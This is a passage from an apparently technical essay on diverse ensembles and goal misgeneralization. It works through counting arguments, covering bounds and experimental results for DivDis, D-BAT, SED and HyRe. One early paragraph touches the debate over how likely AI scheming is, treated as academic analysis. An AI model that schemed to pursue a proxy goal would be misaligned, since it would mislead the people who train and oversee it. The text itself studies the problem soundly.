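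A bigger problem with the comparison is that testing on new examples from the same source can detect overfitting but not a proxy, as the chest X-ray example showed. Success on new examples is good evidence that training strongly favors some rules, but it does not show that training favors the intended goal over a simple proxy.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges likens counting arguments to the creationist claim that evolution could not have found working proteins because they are such a small fraction of possible ones. Neither evolution nor training picks at random. But natural selection favors proteins that work, while the training labels favor the intended goal no more than any proxy that fits them. Any preference among these goals must come from the learning method's inductive bias.

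In the general form that *counting arguments in ai safety* sets out, if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". The dispute is over how strong a reason inductive bias gives us to expect Ys, and counting the Xs more carefully will not settle it.

Experiments with simple agents suggest that the bias is regular but changes with the setup. Brown and Young's agents had more consistent preferences than equal probabilities would produce. They tended to favor shape, while Langosco and colleagues' maze agent favored color. Benoit and colleagues found that image classifiers trained to disagree were also sensitive to the setup. Replacing the best network design and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. None of these systems was capable of scheming, so the results are evidence about counting arguments in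 general but provide little evidence about how likely scheming is.

The case for diverse ensembles also appeals to indifference, but to guide what designers should believe before they collect more labels. Lee and colleagues argue that the training data alone give "insufficient reason to prefer any member" of the set of rules that fit, so people should keep many of them under consideration. This argument does not depend on training producing each rule equally often, so Belrose and Pope's objection does not refute it.

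### An effective number of candidates

Prediction depends on how likely the learning method is to produce each candidate. Let wᵢ be the share of training runs that would end at candidate i if designers repeated training many times from new random starts. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) uses a closely related distribution over the models that one learning algorithm produces from different samples of the same size.

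Two independent runs both end at candidate i with probability wᵢ². The probability that they end at the same candidate, whichever it is, is therefore Σ wᵢ². If there were N candidates with equal weights, that probability would be 1/N. This gives a natural definition of the effective number of candidates:

N = 1 / Σ wᵢ²

The weights below for the four-cue example are invented. They describe a learning method that usually picks the background, and the last 5% of the weight is spread evenly over all the remaining candidates.

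| Candidate | Weight | Contribution to Σ wᵢ² |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.60 | 0.3600 |
| Animal | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Lighting | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Watermark | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| The other 16,380 together | 0.05 | less than 0.000001 |

The contributions add up to 0.4125, so the effective number is 1/0.4125, or about 2.4. If all the weights were equal, it would be 16,384.

Squaring the weights leaves the small ones with almost no influence. Another common formula, the exponential of −Σ wᵢ · ln wᵢ, gives them more and produces about 5.2 for the same weights. How many hypotheses an ensemble needs to cover the candidates is a separate problem, so neither result means that two or five would be enough.

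A low effective number also doesn't mean that training has probably found the intended goal. In this example, the intended goal is the animal rule, which turns up in one run in five. If the animal and watermark rules swapped weights, the effective number would stay at 2.4, but the chance of getting the animal rule would fall to one in twenty.

Designers could estimate the effective number by training several networks and counting the pairs that match. Twenty runs make 190 pairs, and with these weights about 78 of them would match on average, so the estimate would be 190/78, or 2.4 again. Real networks almost never match on every input, so designers would have to count two networks as the same candidate when they disagree at a rate below some threshold, and the estimate would depend on that threshold.

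The average agreement between runs is not enough to estimate the effective number of rules. Suppose runs are equally likely to learn either of two rules, which differ on 30% of inputs. Half of all pairs of runs agree completely and the other half agree on 70% of inputs, so the average is 85%. The average would be almost the same with a thousand equally likely rules, each differing from every other on 15% of inputs, but the effective number would be 1,000 instead of 2.

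Repeated training is also a poor way to find the rare candidates. In the example, about one run in twenty ends at one of the 16,380 others, but each has only about a three in a million chance of appearing in a given run. It would take around 330,000 runs on average to find a particular one.

Training hypotheses to disagree changes these weights, but many candidates still tie for the lowest penalty. If the first hypothesis uses the background, all sixteen arrangements are equally common, and the designers expect equal proportions of "yes" and "no", then 1,225 of the 16,384 candidates have the lowest possible DivDis penalty. Each answers "yes" on exactly four of the eight grass arrangements and four of the eight sand arrangements. Three of them are the animal, lighting and watermark rules, and the other 1,222 use more than one cue. Only the network's inductive bias determines which one the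 second hypothesis learns.

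## How many hypotheses are needed to cover thousands of proxies?

If more than a thousand rules are equally good choices for the second hypothesis, the obvious response is to train more hypotheses. The number needed depends on what the ensemble is for. In the four-cue example, which has 16,384 candidates, two hypotheses are enough to flag every proxy. Guaranteeing that one of the hypotheses comes within two errors of the intended goal, whichever candidate that is, takes at least 155. Guaranteeing that the ensemble contains the intended goal takes all 16,384.

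Each candidate in this example amounts to a list of 14 yes/no answers, one for each arrangement that mixes the cues, so covering the candidates means covering every possible list.

### Two hypotheses can flag every proxy

The background rule and the contrary rule disagree on all 14 mixed arrangements, so that pair flags every proxy. At least two hypotheses are needed, and two are enough for any number of candidates, as long as the two disagree wherever training leaves the answer open.

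People then have to label at least one photograph of every disputed arrangement. Each label settles only one arrangement, so two candidates still remain after 13 labels. Fourteen labels would be enough for someone who knew the four cues and could pick out one photograph of each arrangement. Someone labeling disputed photographs at random would need about 46 labels on average to see every arrangement. If no photograph's label settled any other photograph, people would have to label the whole pool, which they could have done without training an ensemble.

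The members of a larger ensemble would still have to disagree on all 14 arrangements to flag every proxy, because for each arrangement there is a proxy that differs from the intended goal only there.

Designers can use fewer labels if they accept missing some proxies. The animal rule and the background rule disagree on eight of the 14 arrangements. If the animal rule is the intended goal, the pair misses only the proxies that match the animal rule on all eight. There are 2⁶ − 1 = 63 of these, one for each way of getting at least one of the other six answers wrong. The pair therefore flags 99.6% of the 16,383 proxies without labels for the other six arrangements. But that percentage weights every proxy equally, and a network might be far more likely to learn one of the 63 than a typical proxy among the other 16,320.

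### Coming close takes at least 155

Suppose designers want at least one hypothesis to make at most two errors on the 14 mixed arrangements. That is a disagreement rate of at most 12.5% on the full pool of 16.

Each hypothesis is within two arrangements of only 106 candidates. It matches one exactly, differs from 14 on one arrangement, and differs from 91 on two, since there are 14 × 13/2 = 91 ways to choose two arrangements. For K hypotheses to cover all 16,384 candidates within that distance, 106 × K must be at least 16,384, so K must be at least 155. Mathematicians call this the sphere-covering bound, because the candidates within a given distance of a hypothesis form a kind of sphere around it.

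| Errors allowed on the 14 arrangements | Disagreement rate on the pool | Candidates within reach of one hypothesis | Lower bound on K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 16,384 |
| 1 | 6.25% | 15 | 1,093 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 106 | 155 |
| 3 | 18.75% | 470 | 35 |
| 4 | 25% | 1,471 | 12 |
| 7 | 43.75% | 9,908 | 2 |

The top row requires the ensemble to contain every candidate. A hypothesis can match only one candidate on the whole pool, so the ensemble needs as many hypotheses as there are candidates. In the bottom row, any hypothesis and its opposite are enough, because one of the two must be right on at least seven of the 14 arrangements, which is no better than guessing.

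The true minimum is usually higher than the bound because the spheres overlap. For two errors, 256 hypotheses are enough. We can construct them by splitting the 14 arrangements into two groups of seven. The Hamming code has 16 patterns of seven answers, and every possible pattern is within one error of one of them. Combining each pattern for the first group with each pattern for the second gives 16 × 16 = 256 hypotheses. Every candidate then differs from some hypothesis by at most one error in each group, or two in total. The minimum therefore lies between 155 and 256. Exact values are hard to find, so *Tables for Bounds on Covering Codes*, from the Hungarian computer science institute SZTAKI, lists the best known lower and upper bounds for lists of up to 33 yes/no answers.

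These numbers grow very quickly with the size of the pool. For 100 photographs whose answers are all open, and up to 10 errors, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ hypotheses. Benoit and colleagues point out that if a network is flexible enough to produce any labeling, n new inputs with q possible classes can be labeled in q^n ways, so covering them may take exponentially many hypotheses. One of their datasets has 65 categories of household and office objects, so ten of its photographs have about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ possible labelings.

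Lee and colleagues treat two rules as the same if they give identical answers on the whole pool. They point out that this turns a search over infinitely many functions into a comparison of finite sets of answers. But without further restrictions, a pool of n yes/no questions still allows 2^n different sets of answers.

In their toy problem, 20 heads were enough to span the consistent boundaries because those boundaries, though infinitely many, differ only in angle. The inputs are points in a square, and the training data fill two opposite quarters of it. A straight line that separates those quarters has to pass through the center and the other two quarters, so its angle can vary only within a range of 90 degrees. If 20 heads were evenly spaced over that range, every candidate would be within 2.25 degrees of one of them, and lines that close disagree on less than 2% of the square.

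If the rules can vary in two independent ways, covering them at the same spacing would take 20 × 20 = 400 heads, and with ten ways it would take about 10¹³. Covering is practical for a very restricted set of rules but not for an unrestricted one. A real network lies somewhere between the two, and designers can't work out where from the number of candidates, M.

### Containing the intended goal by chance

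An ensemble could also get lucky and contain the intended goal without covering everything else. Suppose there are 10,000 candidates and each hypothesis is equally likely to be any of them, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of K hypotheses is the intended goal is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^K

If each hypothesis is drawn independently and uniformly from 10,000 candidate proxies, a set of 20 has a 0.2% chance of including any particular proxy. Because many draws repeat earlier ones, the chance is 63% after 10,000 draws, and reaching 95% takes 29,956 draws, about three times the number of candidates.

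Training hypotheses to disagree should at least prevent repeats. If it did so perfectly but the choice was otherwise random, 20 hypotheses drawn from 10,000 possible goals would still have only a 0.2% chance of including the intended one. Reaching 95% would take 9,500 hypotheses instead of about 30,000, so avoiding repeats helps very large ensembles but makes almost no difference for small ones.

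Approximating the intended goal takes fewer draws than matching it exactly. In the four-cue example, a randomly chosen candidate has a 0.65% chance of being within two errors of the intended goal. Twenty draws have about a 12% chance of including one that close, and 462 draws have a 95% chance.

Real training does not choose candidates with equal probability. If a training run ends at the intended goal with probability w, then at least one of K independent runs ends there with probability 1 − (1 − w)^K. For a given K, this depends only on w and not on the number of candidates, so a million proxies are harmless if w is high, while even a hundred are a serious problem if w is tiny.

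The table below keeps 10,000 candidates but gives them unequal weights. The candidate the learning method is most likely to produce has rank 1, and each candidate's weight is proportional to one divided by its rank. These weights are invented, but they have the right general shape, with a few common rules and a long tail of rare ones.

| Rank of the intended goal | Probability per run | Chance that 20 runs include it | Runs for a 95% chance |
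|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 88% | 28 |
| 10 | 1.02% | 19% | 292 |
| 100 | 0.10% | 2.0% | 2,931 |
| 1,000 | 0.010% | 0.20% | about 29,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010% | 0.02% | about 293,000 |

A bias that ranks the intended goal tenth cuts the number of runs needed from about 30,000 to 292. The same bias increases the number needed if the intended goal ranks below about 1,020, as roughly nine in ten candidates do. If people were equally likely to have intended any of the 10,000 candidates, unequal weights would lower the ensemble's average chance of success, because more of its members would be repeats. Inductive bias helps only to the extent that it favors the kinds of rules people tend to intend.

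Training for disagreement also changes these weights, since it pushes later hypotheses away from the common rules already found. In the best case, 20 hypotheses would be the 20 highest-ranked candidates, each appearing once. The ensemble would then always include an intended goal ranked tenth, compared with a 19% chance for independent runs, but would still miss one ranked hundredth.

### Diverse hypotheses can all be useless

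Benoit and colleagues prove that a large ensemble whose members disagree strongly need not contain anything close to the intended goal. For n unlabeled inputs and a yes/no question, there can be 2n − 1 hypotheses that are all no better than chance, even though no two of them agree on more than half the inputs. An ensemble may therefore have more members than there are inputs and still be useless.

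The proof uses the Hadamard code, a set of 2n lists of n yes/no answers in which any two lists differ in at least half their places. We can make any one of these lists match the intended goal by finding the places where they differ and reversing the answers there in every list. This doesn't change where the lists differ from each other, so every other list still differs from the intended goal on at least half the inputs. Removing the intended goal leaves 2n − 1 hypotheses, each with at most 50% accuracy.

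For n = 4, the code has eight lists. Suppose the pool holds three mixed pictures of cows and one of a camel, so the animal rule answers yes, yes, yes, no. The proof reverses the first three answers in every list, which turns the list of four noes into the animal rule's answers.

| List in the code | After reversing the first three answers | Matches with the animal rule |
|---|---|---|
| N N N N | Y Y Y N | 4 (the animal rule itself) |
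| N Y N Y | Y N Y Y | 2 |
| N N Y Y | Y Y N Y | 2 |
| N Y Y N | Y N N N | 2 |
| Y Y Y Y | N N N Y | 0 |
| Y N Y N | N Y N N | 2 |
| Y Y N N | N N Y N | 2 |
| Y N N Y | N Y Y Y | 2 |

Without the top row, seven hypotheses remain. Six are right on two of the four pictures, and the other is wrong on all four. People who labeled the pictures would notice it, since reversing all its answers would give them the animal rule. The code always includes such an opposite. If designers drop it as well, the remaining 2n − 2 hypotheses are each right on exactly half the inputs, and would still be right on only half if their answers were reversed.

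The four-cue example has a set like this in which every member also fits the training data. It contains the background rule, the lighting rule, the watermark rule, and four rules that each use three of the cues and output "yes" when an odd number of them point to "yes". On the sixteen arrangements, any two of these seven rules agree exactly half the time, and each agrees with the animal rule exactly half the time. All seven also output "yes" on half the arrangements, so the DivDis pool penalty is zero, its lowest possible value. The loss would be as low as possible even though no hypothesis in the ensemble sorted animals better than chance.

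Benoit and colleagues extend the result to questions with more than two possible answers. If the number of classes q is prime and the number of inputs n is a power of q, there can be q × n − 1 hypotheses that agree with one another, and with the intended goal, on at most 1/q of the inputs. With three classes and nine inputs, there can be 26 such hypotheses, each with an accuracy of at most 1/3.

Benoit and colleagues state the yes/no result without a condition on n, but the Hadamard code does not exist for every n. For n above 2, it can exist only when n is a multiple of four. It exists for every power of two and for many other multiples of four, but nobody has proved that it exists for all of them.

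The theorem shows that useless sets exist, but not that training will find one. Still, when labelings are chosen without any bias, a diverse set is normally useless. If a thousand hypotheses gave random answers on a pool of 10,000 inputs, any two would agree on about half, and the best of the thousand would typically be right on about 51.6%. With a million hypotheses, the best would typically be right on only about 52.4%.

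D-BAT's ideal pair of hypotheses gives no stronger guarantee. If two hypotheses give opposite answers to a yes/no question on every input, their accuracies add up to 100%, so the better one is guaranteed an accuracy of only 50%.

Benoit and colleagues conclude that when two hypotheses work in practice on pools with far more than two inputs, the learning method must be steering them toward useful rules. They checked for this steering with the agreement score from *Task Discovery* and found that the hypotheses from DivDis and D-BAT were well matched to the network's inductive bias. They note that the penalty for agreement could instead have pushed the hypotheses toward labelings the network learns poorly. The theorem is therefore strong evidence against relying on disagreement alone, but only weak evidence about what a particular network will do.

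### How many hypotheses can disagree at once

The losses also limit how diverse a large ensemble can be. Suppose an ensemble has an even number of hypotheses, K, and s of them answer "yes" on some input. The number of pairs in conflict there is s × (K − s), which is largest when the ensemble splits evenly and equals K²/4. There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs in all, so the average disagreement rate between pairs cannot exceed

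K²/4 ÷ K(K − 1)/2 = K / (2(K − 1))

With two hypotheses, the average pair can disagree up to 100% of the time. This limit falls to 67% for three or four hypotheses, 56% for ten and 50.8% for 64. When the number of hypotheses, K, is odd, the limit is (K + 1)/(2K). D-BAT therefore cannot reach its lowest penalty with more than two hypotheses. In a large ensemble, the average pair cannot disagree much more than half the time.

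This limit also shows that 2n − 1 is too high for the 14 mixed arrangements, where it would give 27 hypotheses. The hypotheses and the intended goal would all have to differ from one another on at least seven of the 14 answers. According to codes.se, a website with tables of the largest possible codes, adding one place to the lists can always raise an odd minimum distance by one without changing how many lists are possible. The problem is therefore equivalent to finding lists of 15 answers that differ in at least eight places, a disagreement rate of at least 8/15, or 53.3%. The limit K / (2(K − 1)) falls below that rate when K exceeds 16, so at most 16 lists are possible, or 15 hypotheses once the intended goal is removed. Fifteen useless hypotheses support much the same conclusion as 27, but the exact count of 2n − 1 requires a suitable n.

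DivDis has a different limit because it rewards independence. Each hypothesis can be written as a list of n numbers, with 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Subtracting the list's average from every entry makes the entries add up to zero, so the adjusted lists all lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. Two hypotheses are independent on the pool exactly when their adjusted lists are perpendicular, meaning that the products of their matching entries add up to zero. At most n − 1 directions in that space can be mutually perpendicular, so at most n − 1 hypotheses can be pairwise independent. Hypotheses that give the same answer everywhere are an exception because their adjusted lists are all zeros, but they are no use.

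Lee and colleagues estimate mutual information separately on each batch of pool inputs, so the n that matters during a training step is the batch size. For 64 heads to all be independent, the batch must contain at least 65 inputs.

Fitting the training data lowers the limit further. If two four-cue candidates are independent and each answers "yes" on half of the sixteen arrangements, they disagree on exactly eight. Both give the training answers on two arrangements, so all eight disagreements are among the 14 mixed ones. That is a disagreement rate of 8/14, or 57%, and under the limit on average disagreement, at most eight hypotheses can disagree that much. The seven rules described above and the animal rule reach this maximum. A ninth head with balanced answers would have to share some information with at least one of the others, even though 16,376 candidates would remain outside the ensemble.

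These limits apply to perfect scores, and they loosen greatly if designers tolerate small deviations. If designers accept any agreement rate between 45% and 55%, Hoeffding's inequality implies that a pool of 10,000 inputs can support tens of billions of hypotheses. If the answers are roughly balanced, each pair would share less than 0.01 bits of mutual information. The pairwise losses therefore allow a huge ensemble, but they are almost equally low for an enormous number of different ensembles, most of which are far from the intended goal.

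### How many labels are enough?

Each yes/no label from a person can rule out many candidates. If every label eliminates half of those that remain, reducing M candidates to one takes log₂ M labels, which is 14 for 16,384 candidates and 20 for a million. No method can guarantee fewer, because in the worst case each label leaves at least half the candidates.

In the four-cue example, this apparently modest number of labels saves no work. Each label eliminates half the remaining candidates, because half output "yes" on any unlabeled arrangement and half output "no". But log₂ 16,384 is 14, the number of mixed arrangements, so people end up labeling all of them. The same happens whenever every possible labeling of a pool of n arrangements is a candidate, since M is then 2^n and log₂ M is n.

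Fewer labels are enough when the candidates are more restricted. If people know that the intended goal is one of the 166 candidates with a consistent direction, a label of "yes" for a cow on sand at night without a watermark settles every other picture of a cow, because changing the other cues to grass, daylight or a watermark can only push the answer toward "yes". A label of "no" for a camel on grass in daylight with a watermark likewise settles every other picture of a camel, so these two labels rule out every candidate except the animal rule.

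That was a favorable case. If the intended goal were "at least three of the four cues", people would need ten labels, because for each of ten arrangements, another consistent rule differs from the goal only there. So no method can guarantee finding the goal among all 166 candidates with fewer than ten labels, although log₂ 166 is only about 7.4. Getting close to the logarithm requires inputs that split the remaining candidates evenly, and a pool may not contain any.

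In active learning, an algorithm chooses which inputs people label. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes CAL, an algorithm published by Cohn and colleagues in 1994 that requests a label only where the surviving candidates disagree. How quickly labels narrow this disagreement, and so how many labels CAL needs, depends on the disagreement coefficient. The coefficient is based on the candidates whose disagreement rate with the intended goal is at most r. The share of inputs on which at least two of them disagree is divided by r, and the coefficient is the largest result over all values of r above a chosen level of precision.

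For the full set of four-cue candidates, the ratio is largest at r = 1/16. The candidates within that distance are the intended goal and the 14 proxies that differ from it on one arrangement. Together, they disagree on 14 of the 16 arrangements, so the coefficient is 14/16 ÷ 1/16 = 14. The whole mixed part of the pool can therefore remain in dispute even when every surviving candidate is wrong on at most one arrangement.

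For straight lines through the center of a circular pool, the coefficient is 2. Together, the lines that disagree with the intended one on at most 1% of inputs disagree with it on only 2% of the pool. This region of disagreement shrinks along with the error, and people can search for the correct angle by repeated halving. Six well-placed labels narrow a 90-degree range to about 1.4 degrees, which leaves an error below 1%.

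CAL can check whether the surviving candidates disagree on an input without listing them. It tries to fit one hypothesis to all the existing labels plus "yes" on that input, and another to the same labels plus "no". If both fits succeed, the existing labels don't settle the answer. Two hypotheses, retrained after each label, can therefore replace the thousands an ensemble would need if it had to hold every candidate at once. But a network that can fit any labeling would succeed at both fits on every unlabeled input, so CAL would request a label for the whole pool.

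Choosing among K trained heads is a smaller problem than choosing among all M candidates. Lee and colleagues prove that (2/Δ²) · ln(2K/δ) random labels are enough to choose the best head with a risk of failure of at most δ. The best head has the highest measured accuracy if no head's measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by more than half the gap Δ. With m labels, the probability that a given head is off by more than this is at most 2e^(−mΔ²/2), so the probability that any of the K heads is off by more than this is at most 2Ke^(−mΔ²/2). Setting that equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

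By this formula, an ensemble containing all 16,384 candidates would need about 6,900 random labels for a 95% chance of success. Its closest members differ on only one arrangement in sixteen, so Δ is 6.25%. Extra heads require many more labels when they closely match the best one.

The general bound is conservative because it allows for every head making mistakes. If one head is exactly the intended goal and the labels are reliable, a single wrong answer eliminates any other head. A proxy with disagreement rate Δ survives m random labels with probability (1 − Δ)^m, so the number of labels needed is roughly ln(K/δ)/Δ. For 20 heads, a gap of 20 percentage points and 95% confidence, 27 labels are enough, compared with 335 under the general bound. Designers don't know in advance whether the intended goal is in the ensemble, so they cannot safely rely on the smaller number.

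Labeling only disputed inputs also helps, because it increases the accuracy gap between heads. Suppose two heads disagree on a quarter of the pool and their overall accuracies differ by 20 points. The whole difference comes from the disputed quarter, so the gap there is 80 points. The general bound falls from 220 random labels to 14 drawn at random from the disputed inputs, close to Lee and colleagues' usual 16. If the two heads disagreed on the entire pool, as the pair that flags every proxy does, this method would not reduce the number of labels needed.

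## What happens when more hypotheses are actually trained?

Larger ensembles have worked well in toy problems where the candidates can vary in only one or two ways. Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads on the two-dimensional problem, and these covered the boundaries consistent with the training data, including the diagonal line that ordinary training finds. In a three-dimensional version, they measured how closely each model's answers followed each input. The heads trained to disagree relied on different inputs, while independently trained models all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three.

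Adding members has helped much less with photographs.

### From two members to five

Benoit and colleagues tested whether extra members could make up for a poorly suited network. For each method and dataset, they took the network that had come second when K was two and increased K to five. The datasets were Waterbirds-CC, the version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always match in training, and Office-Home, where they trained on product pictures and clip art of 65 kinds of object and tested on ordinary photographs.

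The table gives the accuracy of the best member, averaged over three runs. For Waterbirds-CC, this is the accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. The last column shows the best member's accuracy when the ensemble had only two members.

| Dataset and method | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 | Best network, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 67.7% |
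| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 79.2% |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 70.7% |

Adding members gained at most 2.3 points, for DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, where results varied between runs by much more than that. Switching to the best network gained between 10.6 and 21.1 points.

The figures in the D-BAT rows can't fall as models are added, because D-BAT leaves its earlier models unchanged, so the accuracy of each new model is more informative. On Waterbirds-CC, the second model scored 57.1%, while the third, fourth and fifth scored 45.0%, 45.5% and 44.5%. On Office-Home, the third model scored 62.6%, which accounts for the whole gain, and the next two scored slightly lower.

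Waterbirds-CC is a weak test of what happens with thousands of proxies, because it was designed around only one, the background. Once one ensemble member sorts by background and another comes close to sorting by bird, there is no obvious third cue for the next member to find. But the best of five D-BAT models got only 57.1% on the worst combination of bird and background, so there was still plenty of room for improvement.

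Three extra members per run are also too few to detect a modest chance of success. If each new model had a one-in-ten chance of learning the bird rule, all nine extra models across the three runs would miss it 39% of the time. The results rule out a large, reliable benefit from adding a few members, but provide little evidence for or against a small benefit that accumulates over hundreds.

The gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues, who trained up to 96 classifiers, is even harder to judge. Lee and colleagues tested it with two members on Waterbirds-CC, where it got 33.4% on the worst combination, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary two-member ensemble. We can't tell from two members what many more would find.

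### Why 64 heads did worse

Benoit and colleagues also increased the number of DivDis heads to 64 on Waterbirds-CC, using a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The best head's accuracy fell as they added more heads.

This fall happened because training failed to find a better set of 64 heads, not because of a limit on what an ensemble can cover. A 64-head ensemble could include both heads from a good two-head ensemble, and its best head would then be at least as accurate as either of those two.

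Benoit and colleagues suspect that the averaged penalty becomes hard to optimize with more than about eight heads, though they call their investigation preliminary. A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose two heads are exact copies that output "yes" half the time, and every other pair of heads is independent. The copies share 1 bit of mutual information. If they are the only two heads, the average penalty is also 1 bit. In a 64-head ensemble, they are one of 2,016 pairs, so the average penalty is only 0.0005 bits, and separating them would barely lower the training loss.

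Benoit and colleagues suggest penalizing the most similar pair instead of the average pair. The penalty for the copies would then stay at 1 bit no matter how many heads there were. But each training step would push apart only one pair, so separating many duplicates could take a long time.

The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. The heads' shared network may not compute enough different features to support 64 distinct rules, in which case changing the penalty would not fix the problem.

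### Natural rules that are still wrong

The previous section's counts treated every labeling of the pool as possible, but most of those labelings have no pattern. Benoit and colleagues' agreement-score test shows that diverse hypotheses do have patterns. Benoit and colleagues split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five as the intended goal, and used a labeling discovered by Atanov and colleagues as the proxy. The goal and the proxy matched on every training photograph and were unrelated on the pool.

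After training a diverse ensemble, they took one hypothesis, used its answers as labels for the training photographs and the pool, and calculated the agreement score for those labels. A high score means networks of this kind learn the rule consistently. For comparison, they scored a rule that gave the correct answers on the training photographs and random answers elsewhere.

They repeated the test on Waterbirds, with and without pretraining on ImageNet. The Waterbirds accuracies are again for the worst combination of bird and background.

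| Rule | CIFAR-10 agreement | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Waterbirds agreement | Waterbirds accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 0.83 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Random answers outside training | 0.63 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% |
| D-BAT, no pretraining | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| DivDis, no pretraining | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.91 | 28.9% |
| D-BAT, pretrained | not tested | not tested | 0.86 | 59.1% |
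| DivDis, pretrained | not tested | not tested | 0.86 | 81.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the diverse hypotheses had almost the same agreement scores as the intended goal, so they were natural rules for the network to learn. But they matched the intended goal on only 60.1% and 57.3% of a balanced test set, where guessing and the planted proxy would both score 50%. Two other kinds of network gave similar results, with accuracies between 56% and 59%.

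These results narrow down which candidates an ensemble samples. The huge number of patternless labelings matters less than it might seem, because training rarely produces them, even when models are penalized for agreeing. But many natural rules remain, such as the 32 labelings that Atanov and colleagues found, and many of them can satisfy the penalty equally well.

Pretraining helped by changing which natural rules the hypotheses learned. In the terms used earlier, it increased w, the chance that a training run ends near the intended goal. It raised DivDis's accuracy on Waterbirds from 28.9% to 81.3%, while the agreement score fell slightly, from 0.91 to 0.86. Designers therefore cannot use a high agreement score as evidence that they have found the intended goal.

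### Fifty members on ImageNet

In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024), Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues trained ensembles of up to 50 members on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. They trained only the last two layers of each member, keeping the rest of the pretrained network frozen.

The SED method reduces the computation needed to compare members by applying a version of D-BAT's penalty to one randomly chosen pair per batch. With five members, this took 53 seconds per pass through the data, while comparing all five in every batch took 585 seconds.

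The saving means that training compares each pair far less often in a larger ensemble. At the largest batch size Rubinstein and colleagues used, 256 photographs, ten passes through ImageNet take about 50,000 batches. Five members make ten pairs, so training compares each pair about 5,000 times. Fifty members make 1,225 pairs, so it compares each only about 41 times. Training time also still grows with the size of the ensemble. Rubinstein and colleagues describe the training complexity as constant in ensemble size, but a pass took 2,189 seconds with 50 members, about 41 times as long as with five.

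SED also needs no unlabeled pool. It encourages members to disagree on hard training photographs, weighting each photograph in proportion to the ensemble's current error on it. This makes sense if the training data contain exceptions to the proxy. In the four-cue example they contain none, so any disagreement on the training photographs would mean that a member had stopped fitting the data. The weights also increase overall as the ensemble's average error falls, so the pressure to disagree would be strongest when all the members fitted the data well.

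Rubinstein and colleagues tested SED on Waterbirds, but they used the original training set, which includes some birds on mismatched backgrounds. In ensembles of four, the best SED member got 83.5% on the worst combination of bird and background, and the best DivDis member got 87.2%. Averaging the members' answers put SED ahead, 80.6% to 78.3%.

The large ensembles showed a similar difference between the average and the best member. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects, a single network was right 44.7% of the time. Averaging the answers of an SED ensemble raised this to 48.7% with five members and 53.8% with 50. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell from 85.3% with five members to 83.7% with 50.

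These are real gains on unfamiliar pictures, but the best single SED member was only about as good as the best member of the ensembles that Rubinstein and colleagues used for comparison. One of those was an ordinary ensemble whose members differed in their training settings. Increasing it from five members to 50 raised its best member's score on ImageNet-R by just 0.2 points, from 45.4% to 45.6%.

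Disagreement was also harmful in one SED ensemble, which Rubinstein and colleagues tuned so that disagreement among its five members would pick out corrupted photographs. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the members gave five different answers almost every time, and the ensemble's accuracy was 1.0%. At most one of five different answers can be right, so the members' average accuracy could be at most about 20%. Another SED ensemble, tuned to recognize photographs from other collections, kept an accuracy of 82.9%.

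Adding members did not clearly make disagreement a more reliable warning either. Rubinstein and colleagues calculated the chance that a photograph from another source, or a corrupted one, would cause more disagreement than an ordinary ImageNet photograph, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This chance fell from 0.941 with five members to 0.878 with 50 for photographs from the OpenImages collection, and from 0.686 to 0.600 for mildly corrupted ImageNet photographs. Comparing ten members per batch instead of two raised the OpenImages figure from 0.878 to only 0.896, so the lack of comparisons does not seem to explain the whole drop. However, in a separate comparison in the same paper, larger ensembles detected mild corruption slightly better, so the evidence is mixed.

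### A hundred heads on one reward model

A reward model is a network that scores a chatbot's possible responses. It is usually trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. People want different things from a chatbot, so the same set of choices can fit many preferences. Yoonho Lee, first author of the DivDis paper, worked on this problem in *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024).

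The method, HyRe, attaches 100 small heads to a pretrained reward model with 2 billion parameters. The heads add about 550,000 parameters, or 0.03%. Each head's score is the sum of the outputs of two small networks, a random one that stays fixed and one that is trained. On the training data, the trained network learns to compensate for the fixed one. On other data it compensates imperfectly, and differently for each head, so the heads disagree even though the loss doesn't reward disagreement.

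Lee, Williams and colleagues chose this approach because explicit penalties often produced poor ensembles in their early experiments. The penalty could outweigh the labels and leave members that were "diverse but inaccurate".

HyRe then uses a few labeled examples to weight the heads. Each head's weight is proportional to e^(−m), where m is the number of examples it gets wrong, so each additional mistake multiplies its weight by about 0.37. With few labels, this is closer to averaging the heads than to choosing the best one. If one head gets all ten examples right and the other 99 each get three wrong, the perfect head receives only 17% of the total weight.

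Lee, Williams and colleagues tested two reward models on RewardBench, a suite of 27 datasets in which a model picks the better of two responses. The table shows the number of labels per dataset.

| Version | Reward model built on Gemma | Reward model built on Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 84.5% | 88.4% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 84.5% | 87.1% |
| 100 heads, 1 label | 85.3% | 86.5% |
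| 100 heads, 5 labels | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 100 heads, 10 labels | 87.2% | 89.7% |
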